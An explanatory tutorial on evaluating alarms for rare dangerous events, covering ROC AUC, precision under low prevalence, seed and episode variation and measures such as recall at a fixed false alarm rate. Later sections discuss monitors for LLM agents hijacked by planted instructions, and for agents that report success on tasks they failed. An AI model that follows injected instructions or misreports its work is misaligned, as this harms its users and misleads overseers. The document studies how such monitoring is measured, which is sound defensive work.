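# Judging alarms for rare dangerous events: ROC AUC, variation across seeds and episodes, and reductions against a baseline

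## The alarm, the ROC curve, seeds and episodes

Automated systems sometimes do dangerous things. A delivery robot might drive into a pedestrian, or a software agent that reads web pages for its user might follow instructions planted by an attacker. Developers often add an alarm, a second program that runs alongside the system, monitors its sensor readings, plans or internal signals, and warns when a dangerous event seems imminent. The warning may stop the system or call a human. Researchers also call these alarms failure detectors or runtime monitors.

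Accuracy can be a misleading measure of an alarm for rare events. If one trip in a thousand is dangerous, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the ROC curve (AUC, also written AUROC or ROC-AUC), and often add the percentage by which failures fell compared with another system.

### From a score to a warning

Most alarms compute a score, a number that rises as danger looks more likely. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous events but also causes more false alarms.

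*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an alarm of this kind for a robot with a learned policy, the trained program that chooses the robot's movements. The policy plans a short sequence of actions and replans before the sequence ends, so successive plans overlap in time. The alarm measures how much the overlapping parts disagree and adds up the disagreement as the robot works. A robot that keeps switching between two plans gets a high score. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs alone, so only about one successful run in twenty should set off the alarm.

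To find out how good an alarm is, a researcher needs trials with known outcomes. An episode is one complete trial from start to end, such as one robot trip or one agent session. A dangerous episode is one in which the event that the alarm should warn of occurs; every other episode is safe. In robotics the event is usually a failed task, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot safety research, give the usual convention: failures form the positive class and successes the negative class. Since an episode is either dangerous or safe, and the alarm either sounds or does not, there are four possible outcomes. Agia's test on a real robot that had to push a chair, with ten failed and ten successful runs, came out like this:

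| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous episode | 8 hits (true positives) | 2 misses (false negatives) |
| Safe episode | 1 false alarm (false positive) | 9 correct silences (true negatives) |

Four rates follow from such a table.

- Recall is the share of dangerous episodes that raise an alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Other names for it are true positive rate and sensitivity.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe episodes that raise an alarm: 1 of 10, or 10%.
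- Precision is the share of alarms that are raised in dangerous episodes. The alarm sounded in nine runs and eight of them were failures, so precision was 89%.
- Prevalence is the share of all episodes that are dangerous: 10 of 20, or 50%.

The 50% failure rate reflects the make-up of the test, and the 89% precision depends on that rate. A robot kept in daily use would fail less often.

### Drawing the curve by hand

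An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false alarm rate it gives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points of one alarm, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis.

Eight invented trips by a delivery robot are enough to draw an ROC curve. Each trip gets a single score, for example the highest score the alarm reached at any moment of the trip. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on failure detection for robot arms, uses this rule. In our example, the three dangerous trips scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the five safe trips scored 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. We start with a threshold so high that no trip sets off the alarm, then lower it one score at a time.

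| Threshold | Dangerous trips with alarm | Safe trips with alarm | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

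Each row gives one point, and straight lines join neighbouring points to form the curve. The curve goes up when lowering the threshold flags another dangerous trip, and right when it flags another safe one. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 flags one more of each, so that segment slopes up to the right.

The area under the curve is the sum of five vertical strips, each 1/5 wide. The first strip has a height of 1/3 and an area of 1/15. In the second, the curve rises from 2/3 to 1, so the average height is 5/6 and the area is 2.5/15. The other three strips have a height of 1 and a combined area of 9/15. The total is 12.5/15, or about 0.83.

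### The same number from pairs

A second way to get 0.83 makes its meaning clearer. Pairing every dangerous trip with every safe trip gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. A pair earns one point if the dangerous trip has the higher score, half a point if the scores are equal, and nothing otherwise.

The dangerous trip with score 0.9 beats all five safe trips and earns 5 points. The one with 0.6 loses only to the safe trip at 0.7 and earns 4. The one with 0.4 also loses to that trip, ties with the safe trip at 0.4 and beats the remaining three, for 3.5 points. That makes 12.5 points from 15 pairs, again 0.83. In general:

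AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (dangerous episodes × safe episodes)

Adding up the strips under the curve gives the same result as counting pairs, because each strip belongs to one safe trip and its height is the share of dangerous trips that score above that trip. The tied trip's strip has a sloping top, which gives the tie its half point.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) made this equivalence familiar to radiologists and showed it on a larger example. A reader had rated the CT scans of 109 patients on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans formed 2,958 pairs, which earned 2,642 points. Dividing points by pairs gives 0.893, exactly the area under the ROC curve drawn with straight lines between its points. A smooth curve fitted to the same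 ratings had a slightly larger area, 0.911, because five steps are too coarse to separate many of the pairs. Statisticians already knew the pair count as the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous episode scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. An alarm whose scores are unrelated to danger gets about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83, but an alarm with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would then miss all three dangerous trips. Someone still has to choose the threshold by other means.

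### Why the same method scores differently

Learned policies and many alarms come from training runs that depend on random numbers, which are fixed by the training seed. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), small agents learn to find a ball in a grid world. The seed fixes their initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the order of the training maps and the random draws behind their actions during training. Repeating a run with the same seed gave final weights that were identical to the last bit, but a new seed gives a differently trained agent. Over 30 seeds, one of the paper's two designs succeeded in 84% of its test episodes on average, with a standard deviation between seeds (a measure of their typical distance from that average) of 8.7 percentage points.

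The difference between seeds can be much larger on a physical robot. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. Each episode had a 30-second limit, and two red balls lay on the table as distractors. For one kind of policy, two models were trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds. One failed in all 20 of its episodes, while the other succeeded in 6 of 10.

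The score also changes with the episodes, even when the trained model stays the same, most obviously because some episodes are harder than others. A robot has an easier trip on an empty pavement than on one where it meets a school class. Cowling tested every model on the same ten placements of the balls, and two tests of the same model still differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. Those tests used a real table, where changes in the light or the exact position of a ball might explain the difference. Reveron-Fonseca also saw the effect in simulation, where each map stays exactly the same. The agents choose their actions partly at random, and replaying the saved agents with new random draws changed the verdict on whether an agent had learned the task for 8 of 30 agents.

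One method can produce many different systems, depending on the seed, and a test covers only a few of them on a limited set of episodes. This matters most when comparing methods. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents under safety constraints, three seeds per method were too few to rank the methods, because their uncertainty bands overlapped during most of training. Seeds can affect an alarm's results both through the alarm's own training and through the policy it monitors, because differently trained policies get into different kinds of trouble.

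### A delivery robot with a good headline

The delivery robot now needs a full-size test. The example and all its numbers are invented, but the numbers resemble those in real papers.

A team trains the robot's driving policy and its alarm with five training seeds. It tests the alarm on 400 trips, 20 dangerous and 380 safe, and reports an AUC of 0.95. These trips form 20 × 380 = 7,600 pairs of a dangerous and a safe trip, from which the alarm scores 7,220 points. The team also sends the robot along hard simulated routes, 200 trips for each of the five seeds, and 4 of these 1,000 trips end in a collision. The baseline, which is the system or simple rule the team compares its method with, has 10 collisions in 1,000 trips, so the reduction is 60%. In real use, about 1 trip in 1,000 is dangerous.

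The team's headline reads "AUC 0.95, 60% fewer collisions". Both numbers are correct. Someone who has to decide whether to put the robot on a pavement would still want to ask:

- When the alarm sounds in real use, how likely is it that the trip is in fact dangerous? The share of dangerous trips was 5% in the alarm test and is about 0.1% on the street.
- At which threshold will the alarm run, and what recall and false alarm rate does it have there?
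- How did a whole trip get its score, and does a warning count if it comes too late for the robot to brake?
- How far could the AUC move with another 20 dangerous trips? *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.84 for an alarm on a physical robot, from a test with only eight successful attempts. The 95% interval, a range built so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if one repeated the study many times, runs from 0.64 to 1.00.
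- Did the five seeds give similar results, or did one of them cause most of the collisions?
- Could 4 collisions against 10 be luck? And was the baseline a serious competitor, or would a robot that simply drove more slowly have done as well?

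## What an AUC says when dangerous events are rare

In the invented delivery robot example, about 1 street trip in 1,000 is dangerous. How far to trust the robot's alarm there depends on its precision, which you can't tell from the AUC of 0.95 because precision changes with the prevalence of dangerous trips and the AUC does not.

### Why prevalence leaves the AUC unchanged

The hand-drawn ROC curve came from eight trips, three of them dangerous. If the robot made ten times as many safe trips with the same scores, so that ten scored 0.7, ten scored 0.4, and so on, the curve would not change. At a threshold of 0.4, the alarm would sound on 20 of 50 safe trips instead of 2 of 5, so the false alarm rate would still be 40%. Recall would stay at 100% because it depends only on the dangerous trips. Both rates would also stay the same at every other threshold. Counting pairs gives the same AUC as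 before, since 125 points from 150 pairs is still 0.83.

Precision does change, because it depends on how many alarms come from each group. At the threshold of 0.4, it falls from 60% (3 true alarms out of 5) to 13% (3 out of 23).

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives that the ROC curve depends on how scores are distributed among the positives and among the negatives, but not on the relative size of the two groups. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, checked this by simulation. They drew 10,000 scores at a time for a weak, a middling and a good classifier, with positives making up 50%, 10% or 1% of the total, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three percentages.

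### From prevalence to precision

Take N episodes, of which a share p is dangerous. There are p·N dangerous episodes, and the alarm catches recall × p·N of them. There are (1−p)·N safe episodes, and the alarm sounds on false alarm rate × (1−p)·N of those. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the sum of both. N cancels, which leaves:

precision = p·recall ÷ (p·recall + (1−p)·false alarm rate)

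This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to an alarm. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

true alarms ÷ false alarms = (p ÷ (1−p)) × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

The first factor depends on where the alarm runs, and the second depends on the alarm and its operating point. For the robot on the street, the first factor is 1/999, so recall must be 999 times the false alarm rate for half of all alarms to be true. An alarm that catches half the dangerous trips can then sound on only about 1 safe trip in 2,000, and one that catches every dangerous trip can sound on only about 1 in 1,000.

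### The delivery robot on the street

The formula needs a recall and a false alarm rate, and the AUC fixes neither. A common way to get typical values is to assume that the scores of safe trips follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that the scores of dangerous trips follow another one with the same spread, shifted upwards. If each distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and their means lie a distance d apart, Sameni's formula for normal scores becomes:

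AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, d must be 1.645 × √2, or about 2.33. The average dangerous trip scores 2.33 standard deviations above the average safe trip.

The top 1% of a normal distribution begins about 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so a threshold that lets 1% of safe trips trigger the alarm sits that far above the average safe score. The average score of the dangerous trips is at the same point, so half of them score above the threshold and recall is 50%.

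In 100,000 street trips, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. The alarm catches 50 dangerous trips and sounds falsely on 999 safe ones. Precision is 50 ÷ 1,049, or 4.8%. On a test set that was half dangerous, the same alarm at the same threshold would have a precision of 98%. Other thresholds give other compromises:

| False alarm rate | Recall | Caught, of 100 dangerous trips | False alarms, in 99,900 safe trips | Precision on the street (0.1% dangerous) | Precision in the team's test (5% dangerous) | Precision if half are dangerous |
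|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 100 | 18% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% | 72% | 98% |
| 5% | 75% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% | 44% | 94% |
| 25% | 95% | 95 | about 24,800 | 0.4% | 17% | 79% |

All the rows describe the same alarm, with a single AUC. To catch 95% of the dangerous trips, it must also sound on a quarter of the safe ones, and then only about 1 alarm in 260 is true. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, simulated a classifier for a rare class with the same AUC of 0.95. The classifier's average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, was only 0.32.

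The absence of an alarm also adds little reassurance. At the 1% false alarm rate, 50 of the 98,951 trips without an alarm are dangerous, so 99.95% of these trips are safe, compared with 99.9% of all trips.

By accuracy alone, an alarm that never sounds would again do better, with 100 mistakes in 100,000 trips instead of 1,049. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) gives the example of a medical test with an AUC of 0.99 for a disease that affects 1% of people, where the optimal classification is to declare everyone healthy. But a collision with a pedestrian is far worse than an unnecessary stop, so the two kinds of mistake should not count equally. How many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one collision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the AUC does not measure.

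The street prevalence is a guess in most projects, and precision depends strongly on it. At the 1% false alarm rate, the robot's precision would be 34% if 1 trip in 100 were dangerous, but 0.5% if 1 in 10,000 were. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, therefore recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences. In their example, a defence against callers who use faked video or voices stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through undisturbed. Its precision is 47.6% with 1 attack in 100 calls, 8.3% with 1 in 1,000, and 0.9% with 1 in 10,000.

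Ho and colleagues also suggest running the check only where attacks are more likely, such as before a large money transfer. The robot's team could similarly switch the alarm on only at road crossings. That would raise the prevalence of danger among the moments when the alarm is on, but leave the rest of the trip unguarded.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem came up in computer security long before it did in robotics. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of break-ins. "Base rate" means prevalence, and the base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring it. Axelsson introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has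 only about a 1% chance of having it.

The main argument concerns an imaginary site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes 20 records out of a million, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Three detectors show what follows:

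| Recall | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing almost a third of the intrusions lowers precision by only 8 percentage points. If the false alarm rate rises even to 1 in 1,000, the detector produces about 100 false alarms a day and two true ones. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

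The argument also depends on the person who answers the alarms, whom Axelsson pictures as a single security officer with other duties. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson acknowledges that nobody had run such experiments in computer security, so the share of false alarms at which a security officer stops responding is an assumption. The assumption is plausible, and if it holds, false alarms are dangerous because an officer who ignores the alarms will also ignore the true ones.

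Axelsson's target was a recall of 70% at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, so a useful detector needs an ROC curve that rises almost vertically from the left edge. The strip of the diagram to the left of that target is only 0.00001 wide, so it can contribute at most 0.00001 to the AUC. For the delivery robot, precision can reach 50% only at false alarm rates below about 1 in 1,000, and that strip can contribute at most about 0.001. Nearly all of the robot's AUC of 0.95 therefore comes from thresholds at which most alarms on the street would be false.

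Axelsson compared published detectors with the target and found that several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At the imagined site, between roughly 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been true. A few of the best detectors came close to the target, but it was unclear whether their results would hold outside the tests. The figures assume a certain number of intrusions per day and treat ten records as one event, and Axelsson left both assumptions for later work to check. Changing the number of records per event changes both the prevalence and the meaning of a false alarm rate.

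### Test sets full of attacks

Tests of alarms for software agents still use far more attacks than an agent is likely to meet. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors for agents built on large language models. The detectors search the record of an agent's tool calls, such as the emails it sent or the payments it made, for signs that planted instructions have hijacked it.

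Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as an AUC or a curve. The share of hijacked sessions in real use is unknown, but the researchers expect it to be small.

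They then ran their own test on synthetic sessions from the AgentDrift benchmark, with 831 hijacked and 825 safe. One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used counts of the tools the agent had called and ten features such as session length. Its AUC was 0.879. The team had set the threshold in advance to catch 80% of the hijacks in the training data. On the test sessions, the detector caught 77% of the hijacks, with a false alarm rate of 19%.

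In the test set, where half the sessions were hijacked, these rates give a precision of about 80%. At a prevalence of 2%, precision falls to 7.6%, or 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, the robot's prevalence on the street, it is 0.4%. A small neural network that processed the tool calls in order had an AUC of 0.936. This was only 0.057 higher, but precision at 2% prevalence tripled to 23.8%, mainly because the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold was 4.5% instead of 19%. Recall fell to 68%.

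One detector in the study kept its precision at low prevalence. It used the full text of each session, had an AUC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues traced this success to telltale wording that the program generating the benchmark had left in each category of session, so the result may not carry over to real attacks.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports a related result for language models used as alarms. The models read the first steps of an action sequence and predicted whether it would end in something unethical. The benchmark pairs every unethical sequence with an ethical one, which makes the prevalence 50%, so the paper recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%. This is the approximate share of malicious requests in real chatbot traffic, used as a stand-in for the unknown rate of misbehaviour by models. Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the unethical sequences, but its precision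 at 8% prevalence was only 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical sequences. None of the seven models compared had both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%.

### Which safe episodes are in the test

Even at a fixed prevalence, precision depends on what the safe episodes are like. The AgentDrift test included 600 ordinary safe sessions and 225 "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression raised an alarm on 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones. The overall false alarm rate of 19% is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of sessions of each kind.

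Precision depends on how ordinary and hard safe sessions are weighted. At 2% prevalence, with the same detector, threshold and attacks, Abbasi and colleagues found a precision of 0.117 when all the safe sessions were ordinary, 0.076 with the actual mix, and 0.039 when all were hard.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that has a language model judge whether an agent's actions still serve its user. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged about 88% of hijacked sessions in one benchmark and 87% in another, but it also flagged 3.8% of safe sessions in the first and 31.3% in the second. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 0.320 on the first benchmark and 0.054 on the second, almost entirely because it flagged safe sessions at different rates.

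The AUC depends on this mix too. Every pair contains one safe episode, so the AUC is an average over the kinds of safe episode, weighted by their shares. Suppose the robot's team adds 380 night-time trips through empty streets to its test, all scored lower than any dangerous trip. Each of the 7,600 new pairs counts as a full point. The total becomes 14,820 points from 15,200 pairs, and the AUC rises from 0.95 to 0.975 even though the alarm is no better.

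Richardson and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real data by predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding or removing negatives at random left the AUC unchanged, while adding many copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it. Both changes altered the share of positives, but only the second made the negatives easier to classify on average.

Hard negatives are still worth including in a test because they show where an alarm fails, but they should not stand in for ordinary traffic. Ho and colleagues warn that the false alarm rate on hard negatives may be higher than in normal use, and they advise estimating the rate from normal traffic or adjusting it to match. The adjustment is easy if the rate is reported separately for each kind of safe episode. If hard sessions made up 5% of the safe sessions in real use, the logistic regression would have a false alarm rate of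 about 13% and, at 2% prevalence, a precision of about 11%.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as safe. AgentDrift contains failed attacks, in which someone planted instructions but the agent did not follow them. The logistic regression flagged 21.8% of these. These alarms are false by definition because no hijack took place, but a security team might still want to know about the attempts.

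### The case for a measure without prevalence

Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the AUC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare, because people misread the false alarm rate. A rate of 1% looks negligible on the plot but may mean 999 false alarms. Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve describes the classifier, while precision also depends on the particular dataset. In one of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also finds no grounds for calling the AUC misleading when positives are rare, but agrees that the AUC does not fully describe a model's performance.

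Both camps accept the arithmetic. One advantage of a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence is that teams can test alarms with an unrealistically large share of dangerous episodes. At the street rate of 1 in 1,000, the robot's team would need about 20,000 trips to see 20 dangerous ones, but its test included 20 in only 400 trips. The team can put the recall and false alarm rate from such a test straight into the precision formula with the street prevalence. The number of safe trips still limits what the team can learn. With 380 safe trips, a false alarm rate of 1% amounts to about four false alarms, and a rate of 1 in 2,000 would probably produce none.

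AUC also makes it easier to compare results from test sets with different shares of dangerous trips. If a second team tests its alarm on a set with 30% dangerous trips, the higher share alone will raise its precision, but the two AUCs remain comparable. This holds only if the kinds of dangerous and safe episodes stay the same, and whatever changes the prevalence often changes the episodes too. On icy days, for example, the robot may have more dangerous trips because it skids, and an alarm that learned to recognise pedestrians stepping into the road may be poor at predicting skids. Its recall and AUC would then differ from the test results.

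### What a high AUC establishes and what a low one rules out

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves an identity that makes a high AUC easier to interpret. Setting the threshold at the score of each dangerous episode in turn gives one false alarm rate per dangerous episode, and the AUC is 1 minus the average of those rates. In the example with eight trips, the rates are 0, 1/5 and 1.5/5, with the tie counted as half a false alarm. Their average is 1/6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

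For the delivery robot, an AUC of 0.95 therefore means that on average 5% of safe trips score higher than a dangerous one. This is evidence that the score carries information about danger, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 20 dangerous trips. In 100,000 street trips, an average of 4,995 safe trips would score higher than a dangerous one.

Such a ranking can still be useful. At the 1% false alarm rate, the alarm flags about 1 trip in 95, and those trips are 48 times as likely to be dangerous as the average trip. Twenty false alarms for every true one may be acceptable if the robot responds by slowing down for a few seconds, but probably not if a person has to take over the controls each time.

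The average hides a great deal, because alarms with the same AUC can have very different curves. Two extreme cases, both with an AUC of 0.95 on the street, show how different:

- In the first, 5% of safe trips, perhaps those past a school gate, score higher than every dangerous trip. All other safe trips score lower than every dangerous one. The alarm cannot catch a single dangerous trip without also sounding on those 4,995 safe trips, so its precision never exceeds 2%.
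- In the second, 95 of the 100 dangerous trips score higher than every safe trip, and the other five score lower than every safe trip. The alarm can catch 95 dangerous trips without a single false alarm.

Real alarms lie between these extremes, and a higher AUC does not guarantee a better operating point. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested alarms that read the internal signals of language models, with thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate within 5%. An alarm with an AUC of 0.957 on one dataset had a recall of 64%, while an alarm with an AUC of 0.935 on another had a recall of 72%.

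A low AUC permits firmer conclusions. Sameni shows that, for any operating point, the AUC must be at least recall × (1 − false alarm rate). An ROC curve never falls, so it stays at or above that recall to the right of the operating point, and the area under it includes a rectangle of height recall and width 1 − false alarm rate. An alarm with 90% recall at a 1% false alarm rate must therefore have an AUC of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. A developer who needs that performance can reject an alarm with an AUC of 0.80 without looking at its curve, if the test was large enough to trust the figure.

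The same inequality is much less informative about an alarm that only has to catch some of the dangers. Suppose a robot's alarm detects one kind of accident perfectly and no others. It catches 40% of dangerous trips without any false alarms and ranks the other 60% no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, well below 0.95, but every alarm it raises is true, however rare dangerous trips become.

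## Choosing the measures to report beside the AUC

Two alarms with an AUC of 0.95 can suit very different jobs. The robot's alarm (alarm A), as modelled so far, has normally distributed scores with the same spread for safe and dangerous trips. A competitor's alarm (alarm B), also invented, has scores that spread twice as widely for dangerous trips as for safe ones. B's AUC is Φ(distance between the means ÷ √(1² + 2²)), with the distance measured in standard deviations of the safe scores, so a distance of 3.68 gives B an AUC of 0.95 too.

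| False alarm rate | Recall of alarm A | Recall of alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 62% |
| 1% | 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 75% | 85% |
| 25% | 95% | 93% |
| 35% | 97% | 95% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 16%. B gives many dangerous trips scores that almost no safe trip reaches, but it scores a few dangerous trips no higher than ordinary safe ones. In 100,000 street trips, A catches 22 of the 100 dangerous trips at about 100 false alarms, and B catches 62. To catch 95, A needs about 24,800 false alarms and B about 34,900.

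Which alarm is better depends on the consequences of a miss and a false alarm. If every alarm calls a human operator, B is probably better. If the robot only slows down for a few seconds and a miss could kill someone, A may be better. The AUC doesn't account for these consequences, so a team needs to report at least one measure that reflects how it will use the alarm.

### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

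Recall at a false alarm rate of α is the highest recall that any threshold achieves with a false alarm rate of at most α. It suits a team that knows how many false alarms it can handle. If the robots make 10,000 trips a day and the operators can handle ten false alarms a day, α is about 0.1%, and B's recall of 62% is clearly better than A's 22%.

The measure ignores the rest of the curve, so the choice of α can change which alarm scores best. A team should choose α before seeing the results. A very low α also requires many safe episodes.

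Several recent studies found alarms with a good AUC but weak recall at low false alarm rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports an extreme example from AgentDojo, a test environment in which planted instructions are meant to hijack a software agent. One alarm had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 dangerous cases. At the threshold for 10% it caught four. Part of the gap arises because this AUC was calculated on single attempts at a task, while each case groups ten attempts. Another alarm in the study had an AUC of 0.80 and caught two of the 38 cases, with both figures calculated per case.

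A detector with a modest AUC can still catch most failures at a low false alarm rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that report success on tasks they have failed. Its AUC was about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, an alarm with equal spreads and the same AUC would catch only about 41%, so the detector's curve must rise unusually steeply at the start, as B's does.

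Fixing the share of runs to flag, as that study did, is a useful variant for a team that can review a set number of cases. With the same share flagged, the strongest language model the study used as a judge caught 13% of the false successes.

The AUC and recall at a low false alarm rate sometimes rank monitors similarly. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), monitors use a model's internal signals to predict whether it will solve a maths problem. The positive class is a correct solution, so recall is the share of correct solutions that the monitor recognises. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the standard monitor had a recall of 40.7% and the improved one 49.1%, and recall across the methods followed broadly the same pattern as AUC. The AUC ranked these monitors well enough, but readers could not have inferred from it that recall was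 below 50%.

### False alarm rate at a required recall

A team that can tolerate very few misses can instead set a required recall and report the lowest false alarm rate at which each alarm reaches it. At a required recall of 95%, the false alarm rate is 25% for alarm A and 35% for alarm B. At 99%, the gap widens, with rates of 50% for A and 83% for B.

*SkillScreen* (2026) uses this measure for a model that screens agent skills, the add-on packages of instructions that extend what a software agent can do. To catch 99% of the malicious skills, SkillScreen had to flag between 19.9% and 24.6% of the harmless ones, depending on the training seed. A competing model, ModernBERT, had a similar AUC but had to flag 25.1% to 36.2%. At a recall of 95.6%, SkillScreen flagged only 2.0% to 4.0% of the harmless skills, so the last few percentage points of recall added most of its false alarms.

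The study also tested language models that were simply prompted to rate each skill. These models gave only 13 to 60 distinct scores, so many skills shared a score. As a result, the first threshold that caught 99% of the malicious skills also flagged about 87% to 100% of the harmless ones. An alarm with such coarse scores may have no usable threshold at high recall, whatever its AUC.

The weakness of this measure is that a few dangerous episodes can determine it. With 20 dangerous trips in the robot's test, a recall of 95% means missing one trip. A recall of 99% means missing none, so the lowest-scoring dangerous trip sets the threshold.

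### Partial AUC

The partial AUC covers a range of false alarm rates instead of a single one. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, define it as

partial AUC(α, β) = (area under the ROC curve between false alarm rates α and β) ÷ (β − α)

Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average recall over that range. This normalized partial AUC is also the fraction of pairs in which a dangerous episode scores higher than a safe one, counting only safe episodes whose scores fall in the band that corresponds to the range. For false alarm rates from 0 to 1%, these are the 1% of safe trips with the highest scores. Over this range, alarm A has a partial AUC of 0.375 and alarm B has 0.69.

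Some papers report a partial AUC without dividing it by the width of the range it covers. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* does this for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It counts only the area where recall is above 80% and reports a partial AUC of 0.14. The highest possible value for that area is 0.20, so 0.14 is not directly comparable with the model's full AUC of 0.91.

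The same guide argues against the partial AUC itself because someone has to choose the range of false alarm rates. A tolerable rate depends on the prevalence and on the recall achieved at that rate, so a limit that sounds reasonable may have no basis in the actual decision. The robot's test also has too few safe trips for this measure. The top 1% of 380 safe trips is about four, so the partial AUC would rest on comparing 20 dangerous trips with those four.

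Training alarms to improve the partial AUC has given mixed results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* retrained an alarm that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, targeting false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the threshold for 10% false alarms rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms than before. A similar attempt aimed at 5% lowered recall from 72% to 57%. The first result still shows that an alarm with a lower AUC can be the better one to use.

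### Average precision

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Average precision summarises the curve as the mean of the precisions when the threshold is set at each dangerous episode's score in turn. In the hand-drawn example with eight trips, the three dangerous trips give precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so average precision is 0.76. With ten copies of each safe trip, the precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/23, and average precision falls to 0.43, while the AUC stays at 0.83. The AUC counts a tie between a safe trip and a dangerous one as half a point, but precision counts a safe trip that ties with a dangerous one at 0.4 as a full false alarm.

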